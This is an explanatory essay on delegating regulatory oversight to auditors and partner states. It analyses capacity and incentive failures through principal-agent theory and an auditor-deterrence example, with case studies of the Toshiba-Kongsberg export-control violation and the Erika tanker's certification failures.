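# Delegating AI oversight to partners who lack the capacity or the incentive to do it

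## How oversight is delegated and why delegates fail to do it

In delegated oversight, the body with legal power over an activity (the *delegating authority*) relies on another government, agency or firm (the *delegate*) to check that people follow the rules. For example, a transport ministry sets the standard for a roadworthy car, and private garages test the cars. Similarly, companies must publish truthful accounts, and accountancy firms examine them. Many of these checks are *third-party audits*, which are examinations by a body that is neither the audited party nor the regulator. An authority may also rely on an allied state, a lower tier of government, or a contractor that the inspected company itself hires.

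### Why authorities delegate

The simplest reason to delegate oversight is that the delegate has access the delegator lacks. An export ministry's officials have no legal right to enter a warehouse in another country, but that country's customs officers do. Sometimes the delegate is just closer to the activity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, describes a proposal to make the companies that rent out computing power serve as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. These companies supply the hardware for training a model and later handle its users' requests.

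An authority may also delegate oversight because it has access to what it must oversee but lacks the expertise to understand it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside examination of the companies that train the most capable AI models. A main reason it gives for using private auditors is that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, and to adapt as fast as the models change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, concludes that oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) takes technical skill and costly investment that governments currently struggle to deliver. Delegation can also allow oversight of information that should not be public. If a bank published its fraud-detection algorithm, fraudsters would learn to evade it and competitors would copy it. In such cases, *Algorithmic Opacity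 as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) therefore favours disclosure to a restricted audience, such as an auditor or agency.

Delegating oversight also saves public money. If the inspected company pays for its own inspection, the cost never appears in the public budget, and an authority that uses an existing institution doesn't have to build a new one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The cheapest option is to have the inspected party assess itself. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the study with rules on evaluating AI, eleven rely mostly on self-assessment.

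Delegation can also be a condition of political agreement. States that would never accept a foreign or central inspectorate may agree to a common rule if each does its own checking. In that case, nobody chose the delegates for their skill, and some may have disliked the rule from the start.

### The principal, the agent and the inspected party

An authority that delegates oversight depends on someone whose aims may differ from its own. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. A principal asks an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows more than the principal about what it did. The problem worsens as their interests diverge, as the agent's knowledge advantage grows, and as the principal becomes less able to punish the agent. For example, an authority that delegates a factory inspection receives a report but learns little about how long the inspector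 stayed, which rooms the inspector skipped, or what the inspector chose to leave out.

The simple model has two parties, but regulation has at least three. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes a chain that runs from a regulator (R) through an intermediary (I) to a target (T), the party whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. The intermediary provides things that the regulator lacks or could supply only at greater cost, such as people in the field, expertise, independence, or legitimacy with those being inspected. But the target also has leverage over the intermediary. It may pay the intermediary's fees, and if it can also choose among several auditors, it can threaten to switch to a more lenient one. The paper calls the result *capture*, the domination of one actor in the chain by another. A regulator can also capture an intermediary,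 as when it sets one up mainly to give the impression of acting.

Many systems respond by putting a second checker above the first, so that one body audits the companies and another accredits the auditors. But as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out, the original problem can arise again with every added intermediary. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traced this worry to the Roman poet Juvenal. If guards need guards, the second set needs a third, and so on without end. Even if one guard can watch several others, the capacity for guarding may run out. Hurwicz did not think this ruled out enforcement in practice, because some people in power have ethical standards that exclude corruption, and they can discourage misconduct among those below them.

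*The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) bases a general theory of indirect government on the difficulty of both choosing a good delegate and supervising it closely. It starts from a trade-off between the delegate's competence and the authority's control over it. A delegate with its own staff, knowledge and contacts can do the work well, but those resources also make it hard to instruct, judge and replace. A delegate that depends on the authority for everything will follow orders but will probably find less. The trade-off is tight in technical fields, where an authority usually needs a specialist because it lacks the knowledge to follow every step of the work itself.

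### Two causes of failure and two results

In a *capacity failure*, the delegate is willing to check but lacks the staff, money, skill, access or legal power. For example, a father asks his elder son, who never learned algebra, to check the younger one's algebra. In an *incentive failure*, the delegate could check but gains by not checking or by reporting a pass. For example, a house buyer relies on a surveyor whom the estate agent recommended, and the surveyor knows the recommendations will stop if too many sales fall through.

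The result for the authority also varies. *Non-performance* means the delegate never does the check. For example, the caretaker of a block of flats never tests the fire alarm, and the test log stays blank. *False assurance* means the check exists only on paper, and the delegate reports a pass that is not true. For example, an employee fills in every hourly line of the washroom cleaning sheet at the end of the shift.

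A lack of capacity or a lack of incentive can lead a delegate to skip a check or to give false assurance. An inspector with too many sites may skip some of them or sign them off unseen. An inspector who wants to please a client may never visit, or may write a falsely positive report. False assurance is usually worse for the authority, because anyone who asks for a cleaning log can see if it is blank, but a completed log looks the same whether or not the employee cleaned. To tell an honest pass from a false one, the authority needs a *back-check*, in which someone else repeats the delegate's check.

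In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) quote Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. Discovery depends mainly on capacity and reporting mainly on incentive, and because quality requires both, their probabilities multiply. An auditor who discovers 90% of breaches and reports a third of those reports 30% of all breaches. Training that raised discovery to 100% would increase that figure only to 33%.

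### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A factory owner pays an auditor 100,000 a year, and the auditor must report to the authority whether the factory meets the rules. This year it does not. If the auditor reports this, the owner will switch to another auditor with probability 0.6, so the auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly is 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000. If the auditor reports that the factory passed and the authority finds out, the auditor loses 400,000 in fines and business from other clients.

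The authority receives 20,000 reports a year and has the staff to back-check 500, which it picks at random, so any given report has a 2.5% chance of being checked. The expected penalty for a false report is therefore 0.025 × 400,000 = 10,000. Honesty costs the auditor 60,000, so an auditor who thinks only of money will lie.

The two costs are equal when the chance of a back-check is 15%, since 15% of 400,000 is 60,000. Reaching that chance would take 3,000 back-checks a year, six times as many as the authority can do. Above that number, honesty is cheaper. Hurwicz similarly defined successful enforcement as making it less attractive to break the rules than to keep them.

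The auditor in this example has all the skill the job requires, but its incentive to use that skill honestly depends on how many inspectors the authority employs. Delegation spares the authority 20,000 inspections but still leaves it with 3,000 to do. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) made the general point in the economics of law enforcement, treating the chance of catching an offender as something the public partly buys through its spending on police and courts. Authorities often delegate because they are short of inspectors, and the same shortage stops them from doing enough back-checks to keep the delegate honest.

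The arithmetic assumes that every back-check of a false report exposes it. This is optimistic, since the owner may clean up the site before the second inspector arrives, or the second inspector may miss the fault. The table shows how many back-checks would make lying cost as much as honesty if some back-checks failed to expose false reports, and under other changes, each made separately.

| Change to the example | Share of reports to back-check | Back-checks a year |
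|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 3,000 |
| A back-check exposes only 80% of false reports | 18.75% | 3,750 |
| The penalty doubles to 800,000 | 7.5% | 1,500 |
| Three years of fees are at stake instead of one | 45% | 9,000 |
| The owner drops an honest auditor with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6 | 2.5% | 500 |

How much an authority gains from better back-checks, rather than more of them, depends on the share of reports it already checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three. The book recommends improving detection and targeting the controls most likely to be deficient before hiring more auditors. That is sound when auditors already inspect 40% of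 controls, but an authority that checks 2.5% of reports would remain far short of the 15% it needs even with flawless detection. Targeting helps more, because 500 back-checks would cover 15% of the 3,333 most suspicious reports. However, the authority must then know which reports to suspect, and auditors who can tell that theirs are not among them may lie without risk.

There are two objections to simply raising the penalty. First, with only 500 back-checks, the penalty would have to be 2.4 million to make the two costs equal. A small audit firm would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the penalty beyond the value of the firm adds no deterrence. Second, the example holds the number of back-checks fixed, but a real authority may change it. In the standard inspection game, one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. A heavier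 penalty lets the inspector deter violations with fewer inspections, so the inspector checks less often and the violation rate returns to where it was, because that rate depends on what an inspection costs the inspector and what the inspector gains from catching a violation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to AI systems that check one another, notes that later researchers have disputed how well this "paradox of penalties" holds when the game has many players or many rounds.

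The fourth row of the table, on future fees, is closest to DeAngelo's account of why auditors lose their independence. As Simunic and Stein summarise it, an auditor learns a client's business over time, so the work gets cheaper. Competing auditors bid below cost to win the client and expect to earn the money back in later years. An auditor who loses the client early never recovers that money, which gives the client bargaining power. DeAngelo saw a counterweight in the auditor's other clients, who may leave if a false report comes to light. These clients act as a kind of bond, which is larger for a large firm. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet demonstrated the learning curve the argument depends on, and they judged the empirical tests of whether large firms deliver better audits inconclusive. Even without a learning curve, an auditor who wants to keep a client is tempted to compromise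 their independence.

In the last row, the penalty and the number of back-checks stay the same, but the owner has less power over the auditor. An authority might do this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In the example, cutting the risk of dismissal from 0.6 to 0.1 has the same effect as adding 2,500 back-checks.

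The calculation gives the amount an auditor loses under this system by reporting honestly. It doesn't predict how many auditors will lie, because some will accept the loss and report honestly, as Hurwicz expected of people with firm ethical standards.

### Five questions about any delegated check

The same five questions apply to a cargo ship, a medical implant and an AI model, so the answers can be used to compare oversight arrangements that otherwise have little in common.

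1. *Who holds the authority?* The body with legal power over the inspected party may have little or none over the delegate. It can then close a factory but cannot punish the auditor who passed it.

2. *Who does the checking?* This covers the delegate's staff, skill and right of entry, and also how it got the job. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Enriching the RIT Framework*, a companion to their article on intermediaries, stress how much depends on who selects the intermediary and by what method.

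3. *Who pays the checker?* *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a scale of independence for auditors of AI systems. At the bottom a company reviews itself. Next comes a second team under the same management, then a separate organisation that the company pays, and at the top an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today sit on the third step, where the company pays.

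4. *How would the authority notice a failure?* It may run back-checks, compare the results of different delegates, or hear from a whistleblower. If it does none of these, it will learn of a false report from an accident.

5. *Which remedy did anyone try, and with what result?* Money and training address a capacity failure. An incentive failure calls for a change in who appoints and pays the delegate, in the penalty, or in the number of back-checks, and the last of these again requires staff at the authority itself.

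## Cold War export controls and the Toshiba case

Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its delegates met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods to deny to communist countries. CoCom had no inspectors. Each member licensed its own exporters and relied on its own customs officers and police to catch violators. In the early 1980s two companies, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quiet submarine propellers. Both lied on their export papers, and neither country's licensing office noticed.

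### An agreement without inspectors

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. As a result, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and CoCom had no penalty for members that ignored them. Each government also decided for itself whether to bring a proposed export before the committee. The permanent secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

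The United States pressed hardest for the controls and relied on its allies to apply them, so in practice it was the delegating authority, but Japan had legal power over Japanese exporters. American law covered the resale of American goods by foreign buyers, but it did not cover a Japanese machine with no American parts. The United States could still influence its allies, and in 1951 Congress passed a law denying aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the bloc.

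According to Wrubel, however, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions until the Toshiba case because it feared that pressuring them would break up CoCom. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government first refused, then took the case to CoCom because the Soviets could already get such presses from France. Investigators found that French exporters had sold them without CoCom's approval, but France never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American company's application.

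### How Japan handled an export application

In Japan, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) alone decided on all export licences. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the Japanese system about three years after the scandal, found that the scandal had changed the form of the procedure very little. The procedure for a sale to a communist country was as follows.

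1. The exporter told MITI what the goods were, who would use them and for what purpose.
2. MITI officials compared this description with the control list.
3. If the goods were above the permitted technical limits, MITI sent the case to Paris. CoCom had eighteen days to decide, plus two weeks if it could not agree, and any one member could block the sale.
4. If every member agreed, the exporter could apply to MITI for the licence itself.
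5. If the goods were below the limits, the case never left Tokyo. The exporter could ask for a Certificate of Non-Conformity, which stated that the embargo did not apply and made customs inspection easier.

A false description could pass at the second step. The limits for milling machines were based partly on axes, the separate directions in which a machine can move or turn the cutting tool and the workpiece. A machine that controls many axes at once can cut complicated curves, such as those of a propeller blade. An exporter who wrote "two axes" instead of "nine" avoided the scrutiny of every other CoCom member, and only someone who examined the machine or knew the maker's catalogue could detect the lie. Nomos describes MITI's relationship with industry as based largely on trust that companies would file truthful applications.

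CoCom members had some checks on where goods went. The importing country's government could certify that a shipment had arrived and would not leave again without permission, and the buyer could sign a declaration of how it would use the goods. These checks mainly guarded against shipments reaching the Soviet Union through a neutral country. They were little use when the exporter shipped there directly and lied about what the goods were.

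### The sale

According to Wrubel, the Soviet navy learned from a spy ring inside the US Navy that the Americans were tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine's president told his export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Toshiba's own report, quoted in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. A large trading company, C. Itoh, handled the export. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the machines.

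Toshiba Machine sold four of its MBP-110 milling machines, which could control nine axes at once. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives the price as $17.4 million. Each machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller thirty feet across. In May 1981 the company applied to MITI to export a different, two-axis model, the "TDP 70/110", for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg's papers also falsely gave the number of axes as two.

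The machines were shipped in simplified form, and Kongsberg's staff restored their full capabilities in Leningrad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million, calling them "drilling machines". MITI also let these through without question. American officials later believed that the smaller, five-axis machines were the ones making submarine propellers.

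MITI had several chances to notice the violation. The TDP 70/110 did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned the application, and no official compared the machine being shipped with the one described on the permit. Soviet engineers came to Japan four times to test the equipment, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install it. TIMEWELL's *Export Control Violation Case Studies*, a guide from a Japanese vendor, says that MITI issued a certificate stating that the machines needed no export approval. If so, MITI gave false assurance, although its officials may have believed what they certified.

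Norway's licensing office had six officials and accepted Kongsberg's statements. In 1987 Norway announced reforms that included random checks of companies' internal procedures and advance notice to customs of planned exports, so that officers could check the shipments. The reforms suggest that Norway had not been doing these things before.

### How the sale came to light

Neither licensing office discovered the fraud. According to Japanese officials, Wako Koeki's former Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he wrote a letter exposing it. Wrubel reports that he sent the letter to CoCom, while The Christian Science Monitor reports that he wrote to MITI. Pentagon officials instead said they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues.

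When MITI investigated in early 1986, Toshiba Machine's employees destroyed documents and lied, and MITI closed the case. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account in Studies in Intelligence, gives the American side of what followed. The United States raised the sale with Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied it. In December an American defence official returned with fuller intelligence, which Japan rejected on the basis of information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans presented their evidence to a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan denied the sale again.

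MITI's back-check failed. The ministry had a witness and foreign intelligence to go on, but it tested Toshiba Machine's original statement by asking the company to repeat it. Japanese police raided the company's offices only after American newspapers reported the story in March and April 1987. They collected two roomfuls of evidence, and Japan then admitted the violation.

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion to counter. Japan disputed the American view of the damage. Toshiba's contribution to the improvement is also uncertain, because employees who visited the Baltic factory said they had seen a French machine already cutting a propeller suitable for a quiet submarine.

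### The penalties

The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) lists the measures each government took. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with fourteen Soviet-bloc countries for one year, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and the chief executive of the parent company.

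The criminal penalties were light. The Tokyo District Court (1988) fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The convictions covered only spare parts and software, because a three-year time limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The law allowed a fine of up to three times the value of an illegal export, which would have been about $84 million for the machines, worth $28.1 million. Because the fraud was found so late, the court lost nearly all of its power to punish it.

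The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg Trade and barred the staff who had worked on Eastern sales from working at Kongsberg again. Police investigated eight people but had charged only one, the sales manager, when a two-year time limit expired in June 1987. Their inquiry also found other offenders. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* quotes a State Department spokeswoman on a "well-established pattern of involvement by several Western corporations", and Norwegian investigators suspected American firms too.

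### Too few officials or too little reason to look

After the scandal, many Americans blamed a shortage of licensing staff in Japan. Japan had about 40 people working on export licences at the beginning of 1987. The US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488, and more than a hundred others worked on licences in the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. By 1988 Japan had increased its licensing staff to 103.

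Nomos reports that Japan had more than 320,000 licence applications for controlled goods in 1989, the nearest year with a count. Even with 103 people, that is about 3,100 applications each. The United States issued 104,000 licences in 1987, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, or about 210 for each member of the Commerce office. The comparison is rough because the Japanese figure is for applications and the US figure is for licences issued.

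However, very few of the Japanese applications were for exports to communist countries. In 1989 there were about 2,000 for goods and 800 for technology. If the numbers were similar in the early 1980s, an office of 40 would have handled about 70 such cases per person per year, few enough to check why a model was missing from the maker's catalogue. Staff numbers might explain why MITI did not examine every shipment to Canada, but they are a weaker explanation for not examining a 220-tonne machine bound for Leningrad.

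MITI lacked legal power. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that it could restrict exports only for economic reasons, not for CoCom's strategic ones. MITI kept applying the CoCom lists, and exporters rarely objected, but a determined company might have had the rules overturned. The export law also did not punish attempted violations until parliament amended it in 1987.

The evidence for an incentive failure is stronger. MITI's main job was to promote Japanese trade. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* quotes a police official as saying that when his agency asked MITI whether an export was illegal, "they always said the thing was not against Cocom." In an earlier case, Japan's Defense Agency warned that a huge floating dock bound for the Soviet Union could have military uses, and MITI let the licence stand. Wrubel also cites a Japanese press report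 of a memo in which a MITI official explained to Toshiba how to get around the CoCom rules. Norway had a similar conflict of interest because the state owned the company whose exports its officials licensed.

Western Europe broadly had more trade to lose than the United States did. Trade with the East was under 2% of American exports, but 2% to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The allies also tended to put trade ahead of security, as Lind and Mastanduno note, even though they were closer to the Soviet threat. The amount of trade at stake explains the Japanese case less well. Japan's trade with the Soviet Union was 1.3% of its total, and its trade with the United States was about 38%, so the country as a whole had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. But the company wanted its $17 million contract, and the ministry deciding on the licence had the job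 of helping companies export.

### Longer lists and weaker discipline

Lind and Mastanduno, writing with current American controls on chip exports to China in mind, argue that CoCom weakened as its lists of controlled goods grew. They think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. The United States then kept pushing to control more. Soviet civilian industry supported the Soviet military, so it was hard to separate military from civilian technology. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the invasion of Afghanistan. And because members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to help the Soviet army, officials found it safer to refuse sales. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to control personal computers that were sold in ordinary shops.

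A longer list of controlled goods means more licences to check and more goods that an ally sees no harm in selling. During the détente of the 1970s, members, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions a year, and some members stopped asking for them. France later defended its sale of milling machines to the Soviets by saying they were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. When enforcement of a rule is delegated to several governments, exporters in strict countries lose sales to those in lax ones and become less willing to comply.

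The Toshiba sale is weak evidence that long lists were to blame. As Wrubel notes, every member agreed that such machines should be controlled. A shorter list would still have included them, and Toshiba Machine would still have had to lie. Détente may also have loosened discipline regardless of the list's length. Still, CoCom's members seem to have accepted part of the argument against long lists. In 1988, partly because of the Toshiba case, they agreed to shorten the list and enforce what remained more strictly.

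Some evidence also suggests that the controls slowed the Soviets despite the leaks. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Both judgements are tentative, and Mountain was assessing his own programme. The Defense Department later calculated from stolen Soviet documents that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s.

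Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy than to the embargo. Soviet factories obtained a great deal of Western technology but were bad at copying and spreading it, partly because managers had production quotas to meet and gained nothing from innovation. By the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, the West was using newer technology. Even so, by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, which would hardly have been necessary if the Soviets could have bought it openly.

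### Sanctions on allied firms

When an ally would not enforce the controls, the United States could punish the ally's companies directly. It had tried something similar after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Western Europe was helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline, and the United States extended its sanctions to European companies that used American technology. European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

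The United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982, but they continued to hurt some American companies. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that Caterpillar, which had a contract for about $100 million of pipelaying machines, could not regain its Soviet business. General Electric recovered its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or planning to make the equipment themselves. A foreign company that stops using American parts also escapes American re-export controls, so this kind of sanction can reduce the authority's future power over its delegates' firms.

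The Toshiba case gave the United States a better claim, because the companies had broken a rule that their own governments accepted. In the summer of 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment that would have banned imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. Toshiba stood to lose up to $4 billion a year in sales. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that they would invite retaliation and reduce allied support for stronger controls. It also wanted to keep the standards vague so exporters could not work out how much they could get away with. In August 1988 Congress passed a trade law that included sanctions against the firms.

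By then Japan had changed its system. In September 1987 its parliament raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to match. MITI began to require the original sales contract with each application and asked exporters to set up internal compliance programmes, which nearly 2,200 companies did. Nomos counts at least five other criminal cases in the three years after the scandal, compared with no more than three public prosecutions in the previous thirty-five years. Japan's exports to the Soviet Union fell by about 20%, and one Eastern European trade official complained that Japanese companies were too frightened to meet him.

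These changes came before the sanctions became law, so only the threat of sanctions could have contributed to them. Newspaper exposure and direct pressure from the American government came in the same months, and nobody can say how much each achieved. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reports that Japanese officials wanted President Reagan to veto the bill and argued that sanctions would set back their work against illegal exports. Nomos found no sign of such a setback around 1990. It describes Japan's enforcement as far more rigorous than before, and Japan as more active within CoCom. But the Soviet bloc was already breaking up, so the new system never faced a long test.

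MITI also still had a conflict of interest. The new law let the Foreign Ministry give its views on security cases, but a senior official there told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "entirely up to" MITI whether to refer a case to the ministry. A Japanese trade specialist thought companies cared more about the American reaction than about any danger from the technology. If he was right, they would stay cautious only as long as the Americans kept watching.

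Sanctions on Toshiba also threatened American businesses and jobs. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* lists IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox among the American firms that bought parts from Toshiba companies and feared an import ban. Toshiba employed about 4,100 people in the United States. Kongsberg, by contrast, sold almost nothing there apart from missiles for the US Navy, so an import ban would barely have affected it.

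The dispute also made US officials less receptive to evidence of further violations. In August 1987 the CIA told officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Toshiba's defence against sanctions was that the parent company was innocent, and Japan denied the new allegation. According to the CIA officer's account, many in the administration wanted to believe the company and hoped the issue would fade, and pressure on the agency to revise its assessment or change its briefing peaked in March 1988.

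## Flag states, classification societies and unsafe ships

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it, its *flag state*, even if the ship never goes there. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state must make sure that its ships are seaworthy and that a qualified surveyor examines them at appropriate intervals. Other countries, whose coasts an unsafe ship could pollute, therefore rely on the flag state to check it, much as CoCom's members relied on one another's licensing offices.

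The flag state may then delegate the surveys as well. The main treaty on ship safety allows it to use outside organisations (La Mattina, 2016, *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case*). Most are *classification societies*, which write technical rules for hulls and machinery and certify ships that meet them. A society usually issues the same ship both a class certificate under its own rules and, on behalf of the flag state, the safety certificates that international treaties require. The shipowner chooses the society and pays for both kinds of certificate, just as manufacturers pay the certifiers of medical devices in Europe.

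A small registry may have neither the inspectors nor the motive to be strict. Lloyd (2021), in *The United Nations Convention of the Law of the Sea*, an opinion piece by a sea captain, complains that ship registration has spread to countries with little maritime experience and no administration able to meet their legal duties. *Dark fleet seeking Russian protection as US seizes oil tankers* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that some countries even outsource the registry to a private company. *Open registries*, which accept foreign-owned ships, earn fees from owners who can easily register elsewhere. They lose a fee by turning away a rusty tanker, and any oil that spills from one they accept will probably wash up on another country's beaches.

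### The Erika's surveys

The oil tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, a French accident commission, traces the ship's history from its construction in Japan in 1975. The ship had sailed under three flags and eight names, and four classification societies had certified it. Its last owner was a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian ones, and the commission could not establish with certainty who was behind them. Malta, the flag state, left certification to the classification society.

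The ship's weak point was a pair of side tanks, the No. 2 ballast tanks. They had once carried cargo, but in the early 1990s they were given over to seawater, which a tanker takes on to steady itself when empty. Their protective coating had almost disappeared, and heat from the cargo next door sped up the rusting. Surveyors saw the problem several times:

- *April 1997.* Bureau Veritas, the French society then responsible for the ship, found the tanks unacceptable and required new steel in parts of the frames.
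- *February 1998.* The ship's manager, an Italian company called Panship, wanted to move the ship to RINA, an Italian society. RINA's surveyor found deck plating that had lost 18% to 68% of its thickness, with some holes, and judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs.
- *June to August 1998.* A shipyard in Montenegro replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. A contractor measured thickness at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size. RINA's surveyor was not present for all of the work. RINA then gave the ship its highest class.
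- *August 1999.* RINA began its annual survey but examined only the engine and the system that keeps the cargo tanks from exploding.
- *November 1999.* RINA's surveyor entered the ballast tanks and saw that some of the steel supporting the deck had thinned. Nobody measured it. RINA asked for measurements and repairs by the end of January 2000 and extended the ship's certificates until then.

The Erika sank eighteen days after the November survey ended.

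RINA's surveyors evidently had the skill to find the corrosion, because they identified the right tanks twice. RINA then allowed the ship to keep sailing. This looks more like an incentive failure than a capacity failure, and CPEM thought the economics of this kind of shipping limited what classification societies could do. But the record does not prove that anyone at RINA was thinking about the fee. The surveyor may have misjudged how long the steel would last.

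RINA also warned Malta about Panship. In August 1999, after the detention of another ship that Panship managed, Malta asked RINA to audit the company. RINA found serious failings and advised Malta to suspend Panship's safety management certificate. Only Malta could suspend it, and it did not. CPEM thought events might have turned out differently if Malta had. RINA, the delegate, had reported honestly on a company that was paying it, and Malta ignored the report. Panship gave up the certificate in February 2000, after the sinking and another bad audit.

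### The break-up

The Erika left Dunkirk for Italy on 8 December with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Shortly after noon on 11 December, in a gale in the Bay of Biscay, the ship began to lean to starboard. According to CPEM's reconstruction, the wall between a full cargo tank and the nearly empty starboard ballast tank had cracked, and oil was pouring through. The wall had also helped keep the ship's frames rigid. Without its support, the frames began to buckle, and the side of the hull flexed and cracked.

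The master sent a distress call, cancelled it after partly correcting the lean, and turned towards the French port of Donges. Early the next morning a large piece of the ship's side tore off, and at about 8.20 the hull broke in two. The French navy rescued all 26 crew. About 20,000 tons of oil leaked, according to gCaptain's *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika* (2012), and polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

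CPEM calculated that the hull, at the thicknesses measured in 1998, could have withstood that day's waves if all its parts had still been firmly joined. A hull could therefore have thousands of acceptable thickness readings and still have one fatal weak point. RINA's own investigation also found that the failure had spread from an initial crack, but Marine Link's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss* reports that RINA thought others shared the blame, arguing that the crack was "misjudged and mishandled" for eighteen hours. CPEM faulted the master for not following the ship's pollution emergency plan. But it also concluded that the ship would have survived if it had been as seaworthy as it was certified to be, according to Marine Link's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000).

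### Whether a classification society can be liable

French prosecutors brought criminal charges against RINA, people at the ship's owner and manager, and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship. RINA argued that it had been acting for Malta, and that one state's courts cannot judge another state's official acts. According to La Mattina, the Paris trial court held in 2008 that RINA had no immunity because it worked under a private contract with the shipowner. In 2010 the appeal court held that certification was a public service and normally carried immunity, but that RINA had waived it by taking part in the case. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, agreed with the appeal court in 2012.

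RINA's other defence relied on an international convention that directs oil spill claims to the shipowner. The convention protects people who perform services for the ship, unless they act recklessly and know that damage will probably result. The Court of Cassation accepted that a classification society could have this protection, but held that RINA had lost it through recklessness. The trial court had found RINA at fault for renewing the class certificate in November 1999 despite the notes about corrosion.

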